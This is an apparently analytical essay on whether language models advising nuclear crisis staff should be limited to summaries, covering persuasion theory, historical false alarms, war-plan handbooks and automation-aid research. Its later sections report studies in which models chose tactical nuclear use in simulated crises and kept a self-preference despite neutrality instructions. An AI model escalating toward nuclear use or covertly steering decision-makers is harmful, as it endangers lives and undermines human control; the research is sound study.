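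Technically, the duty officer should have raised the call to the level that included Brzezinski and the defense secretary. The officer considered it but decided against it, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. According to Hart and Goldwater, the radar had picked up a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. A few weeks earlier, another radar had reported a track with high confidence, and Odom noted that the report was accurate because the radar was tracking a falling space object. The high confidence applied only to the track and did not indicate whether anyone had attacked.

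### The dispute between Rudner and Jeffrey

Perhaps a model could avoid the value judgment by reporting how probable an attack is and letting its readers set the threshold. Philosophers of science debated in the 1950s whether scientists could avoid value judgments in a similar way.

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and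 whether they had consciously framed the question that way.

In Rudner's argument, values help set the standard of evidence but are not themselves evidence. An analyst who dreads a surprise attack may reasonably flag weaker signs of one, but the dread is not evidence that one is coming.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite conclusion from much the same reasoning. If accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad an error would be, and that depends on what people will do with the hypothesis, then scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Jeffrey's example is the hypothesis that a batch of vaccine contains no active polio virus. A physician may want to give the vaccine to children, and a veterinarian may want to give it to pet monkeys. The same probability could be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children, so no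 single verdict suits both. Applying the stricter standard to both would wrongly rule out the vaccine for the monkeys. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should report the probability and let the physician and the veterinarian each decide.

Jeffrey's argument is a good objection to putting a single flag on a crisis file. A bomber commander deciding whether to start engines needs a different threshold from a president deciding whether to retaliate. A model that labels the file "attack likely" applies one threshold to both, and probably to many other readers its designers never considered.

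Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report that the probability is p, a scientist has to accept the hypothesis that the probability is p, which requires the same value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists have no more business accepting that hypothesis than any other. But he counted the objection among the weightiest against his view and allowed that such difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that his view doesn't resemble ordinary science, since physics books present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a probability for them.

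Rudner seems right that no report is free of such judgments. For a president's staff, though, the size of the judgment matters more than whether there is one. An estimate of "about 20 percent" depends on some decisions about when the analysis was good enough to stop. "Attack likely" depends on those decisions too, and an adviser who would act at 15 percent, or only at 90, cannot tell from it what to do.

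A model can only partly follow Jeffrey when it summarizes reports. It can attach a probability to the one or two claims that matter most, such as whether the rival is preparing to launch. But even "fuel trucks stood beside two launchers" depends on somebody's interpretation of a photograph, and attaching a probability to every statement would make the summary longer than the reports. The model also can't attach a probability to a statement it leaves out. If the summary omits report 11, the model or its designers have treated the false heat readings as too minor to mention, and the reader has no figure to dispute.

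The model also needs a starting probability, which the twelve reports do not contain. It could instead report only the likelihood ratio. Suppose, for simplicity, that an attack and an exercise are the only possibilities, and that the model estimates the whole file is three times as probable under an attack as under an exercise. An adviser who started with a 1 percent chance of attack should then raise it to 3 percent, and one who started at 10 percent should raise it to 25. Officials would still choose the starting probability and weigh the possible harms. This is probably as close as a model can come to Jeffrey's division of labor, although the ratio would be a rough judgment and few presidents would want to do this calculation during a crisis.

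### A reporting policy that doubles the chance of action

Jeffrey's scientist has no stake in what the physician does. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how much someone with a stake could achieve by controlling what a decision-maker learns. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of guilt. The judge knows this, is perfectly rational, and initially puts the chance of guilt at 30 percent. By choosing which tests to run and which witnesses to question, and honestly reporting the full results, the prosecutor can get a conviction 60 percent of the time.

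The same mathematics applies to a warning. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival is preparing an attack. The leader will order a preemptive strike if that estimate reaches 50 percent. An official who wants the strike decides the rules for what gets reported. With no report the leader never strikes, and with perfect information the leader strikes in 10 percent of such crises.

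The official can do better with a policy that always reports "warning signs present" when an attack is coming and also reports it in one-ninth of the other cases. In 100 crises of this kind, the reports would come out like this on average:

| Report | Attack coming | No attack coming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs present | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Warning signs absent | 0 | 80 | 80 |

Half of the warnings precede a real attack, so a warning raises the leader's estimate of the chance of an attack from 10 percent to exactly 50 percent, and the leader strikes. This happens in 20 crises out of 100, twice as many as with perfect information, and in 10 of those 20 no attack was coming.

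The leader can know the full policy and still strike, because at 50 percent the leader prefers to strike. The policy also doesn't require anyone to lie. It could define "warning signs" as fuel trucks together with a readiness order, if these appear before every attack and in one-ninth of the other cases. Each report would then be literally true, but it would omit the conversation about umpires, which could have distinguished many of the exercises from attacks.

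No policy can get this leader to strike in more than 20 percent of crises. A rational leader's estimates must average the original 10 percent over all the reports. If the leader strikes in a share s of crises, each time with an estimate of at least 50 percent, those crises contribute at least 0.5 × s to the average. That contribution can't exceed 0.1, so s can't exceed 0.2. A leader who needs 90 percent certainty would strike in at most 11 percent of crises, so a demanding threshold leaves a persuader very little to gain.

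Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a persuader can achieve as much by only recommending actions, which the decision-maker follows, as by using any other reporting policy. In the warning case, reporting "warning signs present" would have the same effect as recommending "strike", and "warning signs absent" the same effect as "wait". Banning recommendations would therefore not reduce the official's influence. The result assumes a rational reader who responds only to a report's content, so it does not cover any extra influence that the wording of advice might have on real people.

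The persuader gains because disappointing news does not change the decision. A leader who would not strike at 10 percent will not strike at zero either, so the official can accept 80 reports without warning signs in exchange for 20 that persuade the leader to strike. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this generally works when the decision-maker has a limited set of actions and would not take the persuader's favorite one by default. Most nuclear decisions meet these conditions, since leaders wait unless something changes their minds.

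The official's record would also look responsible, because the policy never misses an attack and half of its warnings are right. A cautious analyst with poor evidence and no wish for a strike might have the same record, so an inspector could not identify the persuader from outcomes alone. The inspector would have to ask what other evidence was available and why the policy did not use it.

### What the result assumes, and a reporter with no aim

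The model assumes that the reporter fixes the policy in advance and cannot hide or alter a result afterward. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this assumption strong but give cases that nearly meet it, such as a school that adopts a coarse grading scheme or a drug company that has to register its trial before enrolling patients. A language model with fixed instructions may come closer than human staff, because people can run it on thousands of invented files and count its warnings. But its output may vary from run to run, and someone may change the instructions.

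Without this commitment, a persuader can gain no more than in the basic model and often gains less. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers reports that an interested party sometimes replaces with its own message, without readers being able to tell. In the warning case, suppose the official sometimes replaces the report with a warning, whatever the evidence. If this happens more than one time in nine, a warning can't raise the leader's estimate to 50 percent, even if all the other reports are accurate. A leader who suspected that much tampering would therefore ignore even true warnings.

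The leader must also have no other important source of information, share the reporter's starting estimate, and reason perfectly. Real leaders have other sources, which limits how far a reporter can sway them, but they also make mistakes in reasoning, which could make them easier to persuade.

Most importantly, the result depends on the reporter having an aim. A language model may have no preference about whether a leader strikes, in which case nobody has designed its reporting policy to raise the chance of a strike to 20 percent. The model still has a policy, because it warns in some cases and not in others. Suppose it catches every attack but also warns in one-fifth of the other cases. It would then give 28 warnings in 100 crises, and only 36 percent of them would precede an attack. A leader who knew this would never strike, even in the ten crises where an attack was coming, but a leader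 who took every warning at face value would strike 28 times, well above the maximum of 20 that a persuader could achieve with a fully informed leader.

A model without an aim therefore doesn't deliberately push the leader toward a choice, but its threshold still affects the decision. Its errors could make action more or less likely, and the leader's only protection is knowing how often its warnings are wrong. The aim can also come from people, since the official who writes the instructions or the officer who asks for "all signs of an attack" may want a strike. The model would then carry out that person's policy without having its own goal about the strike.

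### The false alarm of November 1979

On November 9, 1979, a test scenario of a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning display by mistake, showing more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Within a minute, officers at SAC headquarters and the Pentagon's command center noticed that the display did not make sense. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing like it. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) sent Brzezinski the explanation of the incident that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for Carter.

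A threat assessment conference concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real, so officers saw no need for a missile attack conference, which would have included the president. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes, from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way.

Ten fighters had already taken off, as had the airborne command post meant for the president, without him aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear forces had received orders for a higher alert. Brown had reason to sound reassuring, but he was writing within two weeks of the event and had access to the people involved,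 so his account is probably the better evidence on this point.

The outcome depended on officers' judgment that the display was false. After that, there was nothing left to recommend, and in Brown's account nobody had to talk a commander out of a proposed strike. A system allowed only to assess the evidence could have reported that the attack wasn't real, or that it was.

Brown's memo also qualifies Lin's claim in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI system combining the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack. The test scenario was in NORAD's computers, while the sensors showed nothing. A system that read only NORAD's processed output would very likely have reported a real attack. One with direct feeds from the satellites and radars would have received the same contradictory information as the officers. Its conclusion would depend on which feeds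 its designers had connected and which it gave more weight when they disagreed.

Information alone can bring someone close to a decision, as a story about Brzezinski shows. In the version Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, tells in his memoirs, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was already convinced that the United States had to hit back. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, Odom reported that other warning systems showed no launches.

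The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 9, 1979, and Kimball dates them to June 3, 1980. The June date seems more likely, since Hart and Goldwater report that the alarm that day began at about 2:26 a.m. and that the faulty chip was replacing zeros with twos, which would fit a figure of 2,200. Gates was retelling Brzezinski's story years later, so the details are uncertain. If the story is broadly true, Odom recommended nothing in any of the calls, but his first two reports of what a computer displayed brought Brzezinski close to advising a nuclear strike, and his third report changed Brzezinski's mind.

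In June 1980, the officer at the Pentagon's command center called a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But that level of conference had preset steps, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for takeoff. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. If a language model had chosen the conference level, it would have caused an aircraft to take off without recommending anything.

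*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) applies the same caution to a system's assessments as to its recommendations. People do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain that its assessments or recommendations are correct.

The episodes also offer some support for keeping assessment and response apart. Hart and Goldwater advised leaving the job of determining whether the country was under attack separate from the job of responding. They found nobody who disagreed, though they admitted that the question had received little or no formal study. Given the persuasion result, separation has a clear benefit because an assessor who does not run the bombers has less reason to want a particular response. A threshold is still needed, and the assessor may not know what the responders will do once a warning crosses it.

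Brown treated the November alarm as evidence that people could correct the computers' mistakes. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that officials might have been jumpier if the alarm had coincided with serious tensions or a Soviet missile test. The threshold rule leads to the same conclusion, because officials who already consider an attack fairly likely need stronger contradictory evidence to bring them back below the threshold.

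### The false alarm of September 1983

On the night of September 26, 1983, Soviet warning satellites reported missile launches from the United States. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, the system gave the alert its "highest" level of reliability, and the count rose to five. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty, and his job was to register launches and report them to his superiors.

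According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Petrov then checked for visual confirmation, judged the alarm false and reported that judgment to a higher command center. Chatham House attributes his decision to a gut feeling based partly on experience of patchy Soviet warning systems. In terms of the threshold rule, Petrov gave the alarm a much lower likelihood ratio than the computer's label implied, because he knew the satellites could report launches that had not happened.

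Petrov's report contained no advice about whether to retaliate. A language model doing the same job could have passed on the computer's "highest" reliability rating or concluded that the alarm was false, and the information-only rule would have permitted either. The two reports would have given the next command center very different grounds for deciding what to do.

Less may have depended on Petrov than the usual story suggests. Podvig explains that if the alarm had been validated, the General Staff would have set up a call with the political leadership, who could then have issued a preliminary command. That command would only have opened the channels for a launch order. Soviet procedure was then to wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before ordering a launch. Other officers would probably have recognized the alarm as false before then.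 To do so, they would have had to decide whether the missiles were real, as Petrov had done.

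## Options, forecasts and follow-up questions: the steps between a summary and a recommendation

Once officers decide that a warning is or might be real, a staff usually works out in stages what the leader could do about it. A language model could take over any of these stages, most of which the information-only rule does not mention.

### From a stored plan to a named choice

Again using the crisis file, an hour before the president's meeting, the table gives invented examples of what a model might write at each stage. Its last two columns apply a strict reading of the rule, which allows only searching, translating and summarizing, and a loose reading, which bans only statements that one option should be chosen or is better than the others.

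| Stage | Example of the output | Judgment it contains | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a prepared plan | "Plan 7 covers a suspected launch from a single base." | The file looks more like a launch than a drill | Allowed | Allowed |
| Listing options | "The president could wait, telephone the rival, raise the alert level or strike the launchers." | Which actions deserve a mention | Banned, unless copied from a document | Allowed |
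| Removing infeasible options | "Waiting for new photographs is not possible. The satellite passes in 90 minutes." | The meeting cannot move | Banned | Allowed |
| Forecasting consequences | "A strike would kill about 300 people at the base." | Which harms to count, and for how long | Banned, unless copied | Allowed |
| Predicting the rival's reaction | "If we raise the alert level, there is a 40 percent chance that the rival does too." | What the rival wants and fears | Banned, unless copied | Allowed |
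| Scoring | "Telephone 84, wait 71, alert 45, strike 9." | How much each kind of harm matters | Banned | Unclear |
| Ranking | "1. Telephone. 2. Wait. 3. Alert. 4. Strike." | The same weights, with the distances hidden | Banned | Banned, if the order means merit |
| Naming the best | "Telephone the rival." | The ranking is good enough to act on | Banned | Banned |

The strict reading is much safer, but it would also stop a model from drawing up a plain list of things a president could do. The loose reading lets a model do nearly all of a planning staff's work, as long as it doesn't state a recommendation. Stating one may add little if the model has already scored the options. A reader who sees 84 beside one option and 9 beside another will take the higher score as a recommendation, even without the word "should".

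Removing options is probably the stage readers are least likely to notice. An adviser who could argue against a bad option on the page may never think of one that was removed. An option called "not possible" is often only impossible by a deadline that somebody set. In the crisis file, the president could start the meeting half an hour late and wait for the next satellite photographs, which could show whether the fuel trucks are still beside the launchers.

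Retrieval is allowed under both readings, but returning the plan for a launch rather than the plan for an unannounced drill already favors one answer to the file's main question, whether the event is a launch or a drill. The retrieved plan may also contain advice, as American plans did.

### War plans condensed for presidents

The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the US plan for nuclear war from the early 1960s, was far too long for a president to read in an emergency. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff condensed it into a handbook, later known as the "black book". A military aide who accompanied the president carried it in a briefcase called the football. According to *Presidents and the 'Nuclear Football'* (Burr, 2025), the briefcase held booklets that explained the attack options and estimated casualties with "cartoons and color schemes".

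According to documents in the National Security Archive's *Bill Clinton-Boris Yeltsin Discussions of the Nuclear Football* (2018), a section of the handbook called "Consequences" would estimate deaths and industrial damage on both sides, and the nuclear forces each would have left. While officers were still drafting it, General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, noted that a recent war game had turned out better for the West and wanted the section to take account of it. The forecast thus depended partly on which war game's results the planners trusted.

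In 1964 the Chiefs reorganized the handbook's section on decisions to set out the recommendations they would make to the president, the decisions the president would have to make, and the orders that would follow. Retrieving this section would be a permitted task for a model, but the model would be returning a recommendation. The advice would come from accountable officers, which is in its favor, but they would have written it before the crisis and without seeing any of the twelve reports.

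The plan's options also differed less than one would expect from their number. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) lists the five that Richard Nixon inherited, three preemptive and two retaliatory. In 1971, each required about 3,200 to 4,200 weapons. Even after later revisions, the smallest used 2,500 warheads, according to the State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, complained in 1973 about having "the only option that of killing 80 million people". The Joint Chiefs had earlier defended the existing plan, arguing that changes would weaken it.

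Kissinger thought the problem went beyond nuclear planning. In remarks printed in Time's *Crisis and Confrontation*, he wrote that a department forced to present options will typically put its preferred policy between "two absurd alternatives as straw men", so a completely ignorant president could satisfy the departments by always choosing the second of three options. Kissinger was not neutral, since he was competing with those departments for control of policy. By Burr's account, he commissioned studies partly to keep them too busy to interfere. But the trick he describes is easy to reproduce. For the crisis file, the list "Ignore the reports, raise the alert level, or strike all three launchers" favors the middle option without explicitly recommending it.

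A language model has no department to defend, but it may still produce such a list if the officer's request makes a preference clear, or if it has learned the pattern from the many government memos that use it. One partial remedy is to ask for the strongest version of each option, along with any options a reasonable critic would add.

On October 6, 1977, Jimmy Carter became the first president to practice with the handbook in a simulated attack. The National Security Archive (2024) reports that planners had prepared three responses to a surprise missile attack. At least two were probably large nuclear attacks, and details of the third remain unavailable. A computer program called COBRA estimated deaths from blast, initial radiation and six months of fallout. That list does not include fire, which Burr describes as a routine effect of nuclear explosions in cities, so a precise-looking figure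 could be far too low.

Carter found the presentation too complicated and wanted a "more succinct checklist", which the planners then worked on. In the State Department's *Memorandum From Crisis Management Staff to the President's Assistant for National Security* (1977), White House staff explained that the handbook was so thick because its designers had spent years guessing what a president would want to know "without a single clue from a President". A model that shortened today's handbook would also need to know what the current president cares about, and the more it knew, the closer its choice of options would come to advice.

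### The case for letting models forecast

Peters (2026), of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* for going well beyond summaries. He would leave every decision to people but have models estimate how an adversary would react to each strike option. In his example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. A model might estimate a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear attack on the base in Guam, and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii.

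Peters also imagines a president who orders a nuclear strike in response to a Chinese one but wants to avoid further escalation. A commander could give the model several strike options, and it would calculate which was most likely to end the conflict and which was most likely to provoke a full-scale nuclear response. Peters calls this "a single input" among several. But the president has already stated the goal, so identifying the option most likely to achieve it amounts to identifying the best one. The loose reading of the rule should cover that output, even though it is worded as a calculation.

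In Vaddi's example, a model advising on targets during a large nuclear war makes two kinds of statement. "An earlier strike has already destroyed this target" is a factual claim that a photograph could confirm. "This target matters little for your political objective" depends on the objective and on a theory of how destroying things achieves it. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Vaddi gives a practical reason to want such help. If intelligence about a mobile launcher in a forest is slightly out of date, the United States might need two or three nuclear weapons to be sure of destroying it. A conventional weapon already circling nearby might be able to destroy it instead. Anyone who wants fewer nuclear explosions has some reason to let a model present that option.

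Peters writes that if models can predict an adversary's behavior better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use them. Human experts have disagreed about such predictions. At a 1973 meeting that Burr describes, Kissinger expected the Soviets to look for excuses not to escalate a limited nuclear war, while William Colby, the head of the CIA, warned that they might escalate through misunderstanding. If a model gave its forecast as percentages, readers would not see a dispute like that unless the model also reported which assumption produced them. The model Peters imagines, for example, would start from assumed Chinese objectives.

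*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some evidence on how well models forecast one another. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. On every turn, each model predicted its opponent's next move before choosing its own. Payne gave every action a number that the models did not see, up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Claude's predictions missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. These errors are fairly small on a scale where nuclear signaling begins at 125 and the use of tactical weapons at 450.

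Some of the predictions behind the average were badly wrong. On the final turn of one game, Gemini noted GPT-5.2's record of backing down and predicted a conventional mobilization, but GPT-5.2 ordered an expanded nuclear campaign. Predictions based on past restraint failed when a deadline left the losing side with nothing more to lose. Error rates from games between language models do not carry over to Chinese leaders, but a good average from quieter periods would be poor evidence of how accurate forecasts will be in the last hour of a crisis.

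### When a forecast names the choice

A forecast may leave only one sensible action once the leader's aim is known, even if it does not include a recommendation. As with the threshold for a flag, the leader can compare the expected harm of each action. In Jeffrey's division of labor, the model supplies the probabilities and the leader supplies the harms. This works well as long as readers differ about the harms or keep their judgments of them private. If everyone in the room knows that the president wants above all to avoid nuclear war, they can calculate which action to take from the model's probabilities.

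Suppose a model forecasts a 3 percent chance of nuclear war this week if the president leaves the bombers parked and a 5 percent chance if he or she raises the alert level, because the rival may think the alert is preparation for a strike. If war comes while the bombers are parked, the country also loses them. Let W be the harm of the war and B the added harm of losing the bombers.

- Leaving the bombers parked has an expected harm of 0.03 × (W + B).
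- Raising the alert level has an expected harm of 0.05 × W.

Raising the alert level is better only if 0.03B is greater than 0.02W, which means that losing some bombers would have to be more than two-thirds as bad as the nuclear war. Hardly anyone thinks it is, so giving almost any president the two percentages amounts to recommending that the bombers stay parked.

If the model had estimated the risk after an alert at 3.1 percent instead of 5, raising the alert level would be better whenever B is more than one-thirtieth of W, and many generals would favor it. A change of about two percentage points would reverse the advice for those generals, and no record of past nuclear crises could support such a fine distinction.

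A forecast for only one option has much less force. Peters's Hainan figures include a 12 percent chance of a nuclear attack on American territory if the United States strikes the base. To treat that as a reason not to strike, a president would also need to know the chance of such an attack if the United States left the base alone. The choice of which options to forecast may therefore be what steers the president.

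Every useful fact can influence a decision without recommending anything. A weather report can lead people to take an umbrella, yet nobody calls it advice, and it would be silly to ban information because it helps someone decide. But unlike weather forecasts, most of the model's predictions can't be checked, even afterward. People can compare forecasts with the next day's weather thousands of times, while a leader tries at most one option in a crisis and never learns what the others would have led to.

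### "Which of these is least risky?"

So far the model has produced one document at a time. In practice an adviser would talk to it, and its answer to a single question can turn a summary into a recommendation. Suppose the adviser reads a neutral list of the four options in the crisis file, then asks, "Which of these is least risky?" Answering "Telephoning the rival" puts one option above the others, even though the question looks factual and the answer may be correct.

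The answer also depends on which risk the model uses to compare the options. Leaving the bombers parked is less likely to provoke the rival, but raising the alert level lowers the risk of losing them on the ground. To name one option, the model has to rank these risks itself or infer a ranking from something the adviser said earlier. It could instead name the safest option for each risk and leave the comparison to the adviser.

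Blocking the word "best" would accomplish little, because the adviser could ask which of the four options is riskiest, set it aside, and ask again about the remaining three and then two. The three answers would give a complete ranking without using the word "recommend". An adviser might do this without meaning to evade anything, because people normally think a problem through by asking questions that narrow the list.

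The wording of the question may matter too. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that presenting the same probabilities as gains or as losses substantially changed models' recommendations, though it seldom reversed them. An adviser who asks about "a 5 percent chance of war" and then asks again about "a 95 percent chance of peace" might get a firmer or softer answer, even though the odds are the same.

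Human staffs have had the same difficulty. Bill Gulley, who ran the White House Military Office, wrote that the football "raises as many questions as it answers", according to the National Security Archive. A president with minutes left to decide would have put those questions to whoever was on the line. The Archive also reports that, while preparing for Carter's exercise, the Joint Staff was confident that the officer managing the conference could lead a discussion of the procedures, but less sure that the officer could answer questions about the consequences of each option.

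Banning follow-up questions would do more harm than good. An adviser reading the crisis file should ask "Where did report 4 get its information?", and a model that could not answer would be much less useful for noticing that the same informant is behind more than one report. But the model would have to treat that question differently from "So is it an attack?" and "So should we wait?", which the adviser might ask within the same minute.

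### Models told to stay neutral

A developer could instruct a model never to take sides. It is hard to say whether the preference would then disappear or just become less explicit, because the closest experiments were on other subjects and mostly used older models.

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told a version of ChatGPT to be neutral and measured its preference between the two models on a scale from 0 (Gemini) to 1 (GPT). It averaged 0.855 when the researchers told it that it was ChatGPT and 0.023 when they told it that it was Gemini, so the request for neutrality did very little. Self-preference is an unusual case, though, and a short instruction in a prompt is weaker than training.

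Letting a model decline to answer may not help much either. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added a neutral choice to tests of social bias. Models used it, but their overall preferences rarely moved by more than five percentage points. The answers they did give followed much the same pattern as when they had no neutral choice. An inspector who counted refusals would therefore learn little about the remaining answers.

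Some models do stay neutral. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models choose answers such as "depends", and between 48 and 100 percent of each model's replies to general questions about preferences were neutral. Several small Mistral models also stayed neutral in nearly all of the concrete scenarios. In *Alignment Revisited* (2025), Claude gave neutral replies to about 84 percent of general questions about principles but took sides when the researchers described a specific situation. That pattern is more worrying for a crisis staff, because nearly all of its questions are specific. A model that takes sides on a question about three launchers at one base could still give neutral answers in a test that asks whether leaders should ever use nuclear weapons.

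### What models choose when asked

Two studies from 2026 measured what models choose in nuclear crises without being asked to show restraint. Payne's simulation covered 21 games and 329 turns. Each of three models played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, with both sides moving at the same time. The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and saw only verbal descriptions. They could announce one move and make another, and the simulation occasionally replaced a move with a more violent one to imitate an accident.

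Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare: Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because simulated accidents escalated its already extreme moves. No model used any of the eight actions that conceded something, even when it was losing. Peters writes that AI used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the conflicts in a King's College London study, evidently this one, but Payne gives that figure for games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts. The share of games in which at least one side used nuclear weapons can be higher than any single model's rate, but it is a different measure from the share in which both sides signaled.

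GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference. Each model also played a leader only 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so one different result would change its overall rate by about seven percentage points.

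In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models for recommendations instead. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country was deciding and added sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers.

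In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM) of answers. Nearly all of these recommendations were threats. Every model recommended actual use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did. Which country was deciding mattered more than the added pressure. Averaged across models, the nuclear options made up 31 percent of answers when North Korea was deciding and about 10 percent when the United States was. As Jensen and colleagues point out, some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine rather than bias.

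The answers also varied from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asked once would not know whether another run would give a different answer. This is a good argument against taking such a recommendation from a model, but there are no human answers for comparison, and experts might disagree just as much.

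The length of the games explains only part of the sharp contrast with Payne's results. A model with a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so at least once in about 27 percent of games of average length, far below the rates Payne found. Payne's models also had to win a game against an opponent who kept escalating. Jensen and colleagues instead posed single questions, whose options did not include asking for more information or consulting allies. In a small sample where models could reject the listed options, they did so in 19 percent of escalation answers. Most of the alternatives proposed across all subjects closely resembled a listed option. Either study could give different results with the newer models released since.

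Both studies tested models' choices and recommendations but not their summaries, so they do not show that the same leanings enter summaries. A model that readily recommends a nuclear threat might still describe fuel trucks and umpires fairly, and a cautious one might leave out the faulty satellite. Researchers could test this by having the benchmark's eight models summarize the same crisis file, then asking readers how likely an attack seemed without telling them which model wrote each summary. If readers of GLM's summaries consistently gave higher estimates than readers of ERNIE's, that would be some evidence that the leaning had carried over.

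## How people act on information compared with recommendations

Whether a model's errors and leanings matter depends on what people do with its output. Engineering psychologists have studied this for decades by giving pilots and control-room operators computer aids that are deliberately wrong some of the time. Their experiments are the best evidence that describing a situation affects people differently from telling them how to respond, and therefore the best evidence for the information-only rule.

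### Status displays and command displays

A status display describes the situation and leaves the response to the user, while a command display recommends a response. Crocoll and Coury (1990) compared the two in *Status or Recommendation*, using an aircraft identification task. When the aid was wrong, performance suffered less among people given only status information than among those given recommendations.

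*Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) describes a later experiment in which 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a simulator. Ice built up on the wings in eight approaches, on the tail in eight, and not at all in four. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that told them how to respond. The aids were right 70 percent of the time. The simulator also shook as an iced aircraft would, so the pilots always had some evidence of their own.

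Correct information from either display helped the pilots handle the ice, but with wrong information they did worse than with no aid. The drop in performance was especially large with the command display and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. In a progress report on the project, Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) found that pilots stalled in 30 percent of cases without an aid, 18 percent when the aid was right and 89 percent when it was wrong. These figures do not separate the two displays.

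The figures do give a rough idea of how reliable an aid must be to be better than none. If the aid is right a fraction r of the time, pilots will stall in about 18.1r + 88.9(1 − r) percent of cases. At 70 percent reliability, they would stall in 39 percent of cases, which is worse than flying without the aid. The aid breaks even when it is right about 83 percent of the time. A current language model summarizing twelve short reports may well do better than that. But the formula assumes that people trust a good aid no more than a poor one. They would probably check a better aid less often, so each of its mistakes would do more damage.

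Stalled wings and stalled tails require nearly opposite control movements, so even the status display implied a particular response to a trained pilot. Still, wrong information reduced performance less for pilots with that display than for pilots whose display recommended a response. Having to choose the response themselves may have given the pilots with the status display a moment to notice that the aircraft was not behaving as the display implied.

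Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in a command-and-control task of pairing friendly with enemy units, using aids that were right 60 or 80 percent of the time. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarizes the 2007 result as showing that wrong advice made people less accurate than they were without an aid. The drop was largest when the aid recommended one specific choice.

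Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be better in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues qualify this, suggesting command displays for urgent problems such as a stall, where the pilot must act at once even at some risk of acting wrongly. They think status displays may be better when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or when the pilot has more time. By that advice, a bomber commander with minutes to start the engines could reasonably use a command display, because the order is easy to reverse, but a president considering a launch should not, however little time is left.

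### The meta-analysis and its limits

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) summarizes and defends a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. The meta-analysis ranked aids by their degree of automation, which rises when an aid does more of the work at one stage or also takes over a later stage. With more automation, people did better as long as the aid worked and worse once it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

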